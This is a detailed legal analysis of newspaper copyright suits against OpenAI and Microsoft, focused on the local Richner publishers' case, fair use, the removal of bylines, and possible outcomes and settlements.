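The Richner publishers allege that the companies copied articles from behind paywalls. This can happen without anyone breaking in, because some newspaper sites send the full article to every visitor and then use a script to hide it from non-subscribers. According to PPC Land, reporting in November 2025 showed that Common Crawl's software can collect these articles because it never runs the script.

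Publishers have a stronger complaint about the copying of paywalled stories than free ones, because they charged for access. Even Sag, who supports OpenAI on training, accepts that lawful access may matter to the fourth factor in some cases. But a paper might have lost no more than the price of a subscription. OpenAI could also reply that it took the text from Common Crawl's archive and did not bypass any paywall itself. The publishers need to identify which stories were paywalled when they were copied, and what kind of paywall each had.

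#### Failing to block the software

As a fallback defence for retrieval, OpenAI argues that publishers who knew about its browsing software and didn't block it gave the company an implied licence. Website owners can use a small file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors to stay away. In March 2023 OpenAI announced the software's name and explained how to block it by adding two lines to that file. Times employees discussed the announcement within nine days, but the paper didn't block the software for nearly a year. The publishers answer that copyright doesn't require owners to opt out, and that their terms of use and their lawsuits had already made their objections clear.

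This argument should be weaker against a small paper. OpenAI must show that the publisher knew, and an Idaho weekly with six employees may well have had nobody who followed OpenAI's announcements. A judge in the same Manhattan court rejected a similar argument in 2013, when the Associated Press sued the news-monitoring company Meltwater over excerpts from AP stories. OpenAI says Meltwater lost on this point because it offered no expert evidence on how robots.txt works.

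### If training is fair use, what happens to the thirty

Thirty of the publishers sue only over the removal of bylines and copyright notices. A ruling that training is fair use could also end their claims without anyone examining their articles. OpenAI argues, using reasoning that Judge Chhabria accepted in Meta's case, that if training is lawful, the removal did not help or hide any infringement.

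The papers could also lose on intent. In 2026 the Second Circuit ruled for the picture agency Shutterstock, which had stripped identifying data from every image uploaded to its site. Unrebutted evidence showed that it did so mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal information, not for any reason connected with infringement. In August a federal judge in California dismissed a similar claim against Meta, holding that keeping the useful part of a page and discarding the rest doesn't show intent. OpenAI describes its text-extraction software in almost the same terms.

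Both cases differ from that of the local papers. Shutterstock was processing pictures that other people had uploaded to its site, whereas OpenAI gathered the articles itself. The publishers in the older cases also argue that OpenAI designed its software to strip out this information. But the Shutterstock decision binds Stein, and it supports the most natural explanation for the missing bylines, that OpenAI wanted clean text.

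If Stein found that training was fair use but that some retrieved answers were not, publishers everywhere would be in a stronger position to sell current stories to AI companies. But in the Richner suit, only the five of the thirty plaintiffs with registered works could use the finding on answers to claim damages for infringement.

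## Whether the copyright fight has moved to Main Street newspapers

Sixteen days after the local publishers sued, Haeberle (2026), a lawyer at the Patterson Law Firm in Chicago, described their case as a turning point. In *AI Copyright Wars Shift To Main Street*, Haeberle wrote that earlier legal battles had "featured global publishing giants", while this one shifts the focus to local and regional businesses. Haeberle points to the size of the coalition and the tight margins of regional publishers, and also treats the complaint's technical detail, such as the counts of local text in public datasets, as a sign of serious legal exposure for AI developers.

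Haeberle was writing for business owners and company lawyers in Illinois, not newspaper publishers. The article warns that a company could end up in a copyright dispute if an AI product it uses gives it memorized text, and advises checking whether the vendor would cover the cost. The advice is sensible, but the risk looks small because ChatGPT very rarely copies articles word for word and the newspapers are suing the developers, not their customers. A firm that represents businesses also has an obvious reason to tell them that the fight has reached Main Street.

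The headline claims that these papers are a new kind of plaintiff, that they change the legal questions, and that they are now at the centre of the fight. They are partly a new kind of plaintiff, but they raise mostly familiar legal questions, and the New York Times case is still the most important.

Other commentators are divided, and few have discussed the idea at length. The Next Web's *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright* comes closest to agreeing with Haeberle, describing the change in "which part of the press is now in court" as more important than the number of titles. Copyhype treated the suit as the latest in a series that showed no sign of slowing. By October, Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI* described a "heap of lawsuits filed by large and small newspapers", which is probably the most accurate summary.

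### The newspaper suits so far

The table lists the main American newspaper suits against OpenAI. All of them also name Microsoft except the last.

| Filed | Plaintiffs | Federal court | Main claims | Sum sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2023 | The New York Times | Manhattan | Infringement through training and chatbot answers | "Billions", with no exact figure |
| 30 April 2024 | Eight dailies owned by Alden Global Capital | Manhattan | Infringement, removal of CMI, unfair competition, trademark dilution | None stated |
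| 26 November 2025 | Nine more papers that Alden owns or manages | Manhattan | Infringement through training and chatbot answers | More than $10 billion |
| 24 June 2026 | The 35 Richner publishers | Manhattan | Removal of CMI (all 35) and infringement (five) | None stated |
| 4 September 2026 | The Seattle Times and Newsday | Manhattan | Infringement, removal of CMI, trademark dilution | None stated |
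| 2 October 2026 | Emmerich Newspapers and five other publishers | Southern Mississippi | Infringement, removal of CMI | None reported |
| 8 October 2026 | USA Today Co and 13 affiliates | Manhattan | Infringement, removal of CMI | More than $250 million |

The damages sought are a poor guide to how much each publisher lost. Press Gazette reports that nine Alden papers, including the Boston Herald and the Daily Camera in Boulder, Colorado, are demanding $10 billion. *「USA Today」運営元など19媒体、OpenAIを著作権侵害で提訴 損害賠償2億5000万ドル超を請求* (久遠, 2026) puts the figure for USA Today Co, a much larger business, at more than $250 million. Both companies allege that OpenAI copied hundreds of thousands of articles.

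The fortyfold gap could easily come from the rates the lawyers chose. About 67,000 articles would be worth $10 billion at $150,000 each, the top award for willful infringement. 100,000 articles would be worth $250 million at $2,500 each, the lowest award for removing copyright management information.

### Are the plaintiffs new?

The publishers in the Richner suit own nearly 400 papers, about 7% of all American newspapers, while the two Alden suits cover 17 in total. No earlier American suit against OpenAI had brought together so many separate newspaper owners, including some as small as the Rye Record's.

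But small publishers had sued OpenAI more than two years earlier. The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet sued in February 2024, and Nieman Lab's *The Intercept charts a new legal strategy for digital publishers suing OpenAI* (2024) described them as among the first smaller publications to do so. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit, followed that June.

Regional newspapers had also sued earlier. The eight Alden dailies that sued in April 2024 include the Orlando Sentinel and the St. Paul Pioneer Press. When the next nine sued, they alleged that the companies threatened their efforts to provide communities with "quality, in-depth local journalism", according to Press Gazette. The Richner publishers made a similar argument seven months later.

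Alden is a hedge fund with more than 60 daily papers, so it's hard to call it a Main Street business, but a reader in Boulder might reasonably consider its Daily Camera a Main Street newspaper. Haeberle's claim is therefore much more accurate about the owners than about the papers, and even among the owners it fits the Rye Record better than Ogden.

Publishers have also sued AI companies in groups before. In November 2024, a group of Canadian publishers sued OpenAI. It included Metroland, which covers communities across Ontario. In February 2025, fourteen publishers sued the AI company Cohere. Most were national or large regional companies, but one publishes The Republican in Springfield, Massachusetts. The Valley News's owner also owns the Daily Hampshire Gazette, a short drive from Springfield.

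The local papers look much less central when measured by articles instead of titles. PPC Land reports that the Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles. The publishers in the older cases contend that OpenAI trained on a total of 6.3 million of their articles, about 33 times the estimated 191,000 local articles in C4. The comparison is rough, because C4 is a single public snapshot and the older plaintiffs have had access to OpenAI's data, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

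### Do the legal questions change?

The local papers' suit is narrower than the one Alden filed two years earlier. Haeberle lists three legal theories in the local suit: direct infringement, vicarious infringement and the removal of copyright management information. All three were in Alden's first complaint. The Maine Wire (2024) counted eight claims in that complaint, including contributory infringement, misappropriation and trademark dilution, which the Richner publishers do not bring.

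Trademark dilution shows why a small paper might have fewer claims. The law protects a famous name against uses that weaken or tarnish it. The Seattle Times and Newsday argue in their complaint that ChatGPT does this when it invents a story and attributes it to them. For a name to count as famous under federal law, the general public across the country has to recognise it. Even the Seattle Times, with 11 Pulitzer Prizes and roughly 208,000 print and digital subscribers, may struggle to prove that, and a paper as small as the Valley News would have almost no chance. The Seattle Times and Newsday have also added claims under state law.

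Thirty of the Richner publishers rely entirely on the CMI claim, as The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet did before them. The Richner publishers have applied the approach to newspapers on a much larger scale.

The Mississippi complaint follows the Richner complaint closely. According to Bot Mutiny, Emmerich and its co-plaintiffs also call Microsoft a "co-architect" and at one point attribute OpenAI's "impossible" statement to Sam Altman. They rely on other publishers' tests of ChatGPT, and they ask for the removal of their registered works from the models in the same words as the Richner publishers. Emmerich adds one helpful claim of its own, that it is the only source of local news in most of its markets. This would make it easier to argue that a chatbot's answer about those towns came from its reporting.

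Smaller publishers may have lost more readers, which could still matter legally. The Seattle Times and Newsday allege that search traffic to mid-sized regional publishers fell by about 47% between December 2024 and December 2025, compared with about 22% for larger national ones. The title of the article they cite refers to a fall over two years, so they may have the period wrong. Much of that loss probably comes from Google. But if Stein decides the older cases partly because the New York Times is still growing, a local paper could argue that its own market is quite different.

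The other difference is the court in Mississippi. If Stein ends a transferred case before trial, the appeal goes to the Second Circuit, as it would in the Times's case. If a case stays in Mississippi, as Boone Newsmedia's had by late autumn, the appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which could read the law differently. Even if Stein handles the Emmerich suit before trial, it could end up before a Mississippi jury, whose members might know the local paper and have no particular feelings about the New York Times. Of the developments since June, the Mississippi litigation has the best chance of letting small papers influence the law in their own right.

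### Has the centre of the fight moved?

OpenAI still treats the Times as its main opponent. On 30 October it published excerpts from 20 outside briefs supporting its fair use defence and accused the Times of pursuing "an undeserved payday", according to Rijo. It also updated its long-running web page about the Times's lawsuit. OpenAI would probably rather argue in public with the Times than with a three-person weekly, so its choice of target is partly public relations. But the Times's case is also the closest to a decision. Axios reported in September that Stein was expected to rule in the coming months on whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

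Large publishers have also kept suing, including Newsday, one of the ten largest American dailies by circulation, and USA Today Co, which owns the country's largest newspaper chain. Goodman and Sonka (2026), in *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI*, count 19 publications belonging to 14 companies in USA Today Co's suit. Platkin's second group of 26 publishers and the Mississippi papers joined in the same few weeks. Abu-Fadel counted more than a dozen publisher cases against OpenAI in early September, before most of these suits.

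The USA Today suit may be the better test of whether AI companies can use local news without paying. According to PayAuthors' *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026), the publishers attach answers in which they say GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model released in 2026, retrieved and reproduced articles from the Indianapolis Star, the Detroit Free Press and the Tennessean. The main text of the Richner complaint has no such examples. USA Today Co also alleges that WebText had 83,266 entries from usatoday.com, far more than the roughly 5,000 articles from all the Richner publishers in the public imitation of WebText.

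USA Today Co's law firm, Rothwell Figg, also represents the Alden papers that sued in 2024, according to Law360's *Alden Newspapers Allege OpenAI, Microsoft Rip Off IP*. USA Today Co left Microsoft out of its suit, possibly because it is a launch partner in Microsoft's content marketplace, as the Columbia Journalism Review reported. The Valley News's owner has sued both OpenAI and Microsoft and has no known deal with either.

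### How the older cases could decide this one

A defeat in the older cases could bind OpenAI in the local papers' suit, even though Stein's rulings in those cases won't bind the papers. A 1979 Supreme Court decision allows later judges to stop a losing defendant from arguing the same issue again. The rule normally requires a final judgment, and a judge may refuse to apply it for a plaintiff who could easily have joined the earlier case but waited to see who won. OpenAI would probably make that argument against publishers who sued two and a half years after the Times.

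In practice, a defeat for the Times would hurt the local papers badly, because they would then have to persuade the same court to rule differently on almost the same facts. The five publishers with registered works have different things at stake from the other thirty.

| Possible ruling in the older cases | The five with registered works | The other thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Training is fair use | Keep mainly their claims about chatbot answers | Probably lose their only claim |
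| Training isn't fair use, but OpenAI lacked the required intent when it removed CMI | Can still win damages for copying | Probably get nothing |
| Training isn't fair use, and the CMI claim succeeds | Can win on both | Can win, but must still argue over the number of violations |
| Infringement damages are due for each article, not each newspaper issue | Could win much more | No direct effect |

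The last two rows reflect requests by the publishers in the older cases, who want Stein to rule that infringement damages are calculated per article and to decide three elements of the CMI claim in their favour. Both rulings would leave the local papers with much less to argue.

OpenAI's expert examined 68 alleged cases of copied text and concluded that a user would have known the source in 63 of them, PPC Land reports. If Judge Stein accepts that, the thirty publishers will find it harder to argue that the missing bylines hid where ChatGPT's answers came from. They would then have to rely on the argument that OpenAI hid its own copying.

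The Times and the Daily News group have also proposed a test for deciding which articles OpenAI copied. They ask for judgment only where at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. A local paper could use the same test, and it would be much stronger evidence than a count of tokens in C4, but the paper would need OpenAI's files.

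The local papers have no control over how the older plaintiffs argue any of this. When a panel grouped the first dozen cases in 2025, Peter Henderson, a Princeton professor who studies AI and law, told Bloomberg Law that there would be "fewer tries from different plaintiffs to find a winning set of arguments". Currier quotes the remark on a blog about ethics and technology. Having fewer tries is a disadvantage for small publishers, because the Times's lawyers, though very good, have no particular reason to explain why a weekly in Idaho didn't block OpenAI's software or never registered its articles.

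### If the large publishers settle

The newspapers are not suing as a class, so if OpenAI settled with the Times, the Valley News would have no right to a share of the money or even to see the terms. If the other older plaintiffs settled too, Stein might never rule on fair use for news, and the local papers would have to litigate that issue themselves, with far less money.

OpenAI has a reason to settle with the large publishers first. It could easily afford to pay the Richner publishers $2,500 an article, or $12.5 million on the best-supported estimate. But the older plaintiffs would then ask for the same rate, which comes to $15.75 billion for 6.3 million articles. A confidential lump sum or a licensing deal would hide the price per article, but perhaps not for long, because 35 publishers would know the terms.

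Once the large publishers had settled, this obstacle would mostly disappear. OpenAI might then want to settle the remaining suits, especially if it was about to sell shares to the public, because investors dislike open-ended legal risks. Settling with the local papers would also cost little. D'Auria (2026), in *Newsday sues OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright infringement*, cited reports in September that OpenAI planned to go public within about a year.

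But OpenAI could also decide that the small papers aren't worth paying. Its existing deals are mostly with large publishers, and a dispute with companies the size of the Rye Record's owner might look like a minor risk in a share prospectus. The thirty would be especially easy to leave out, just as the Anthropic settlement left out the owners of unregistered books.
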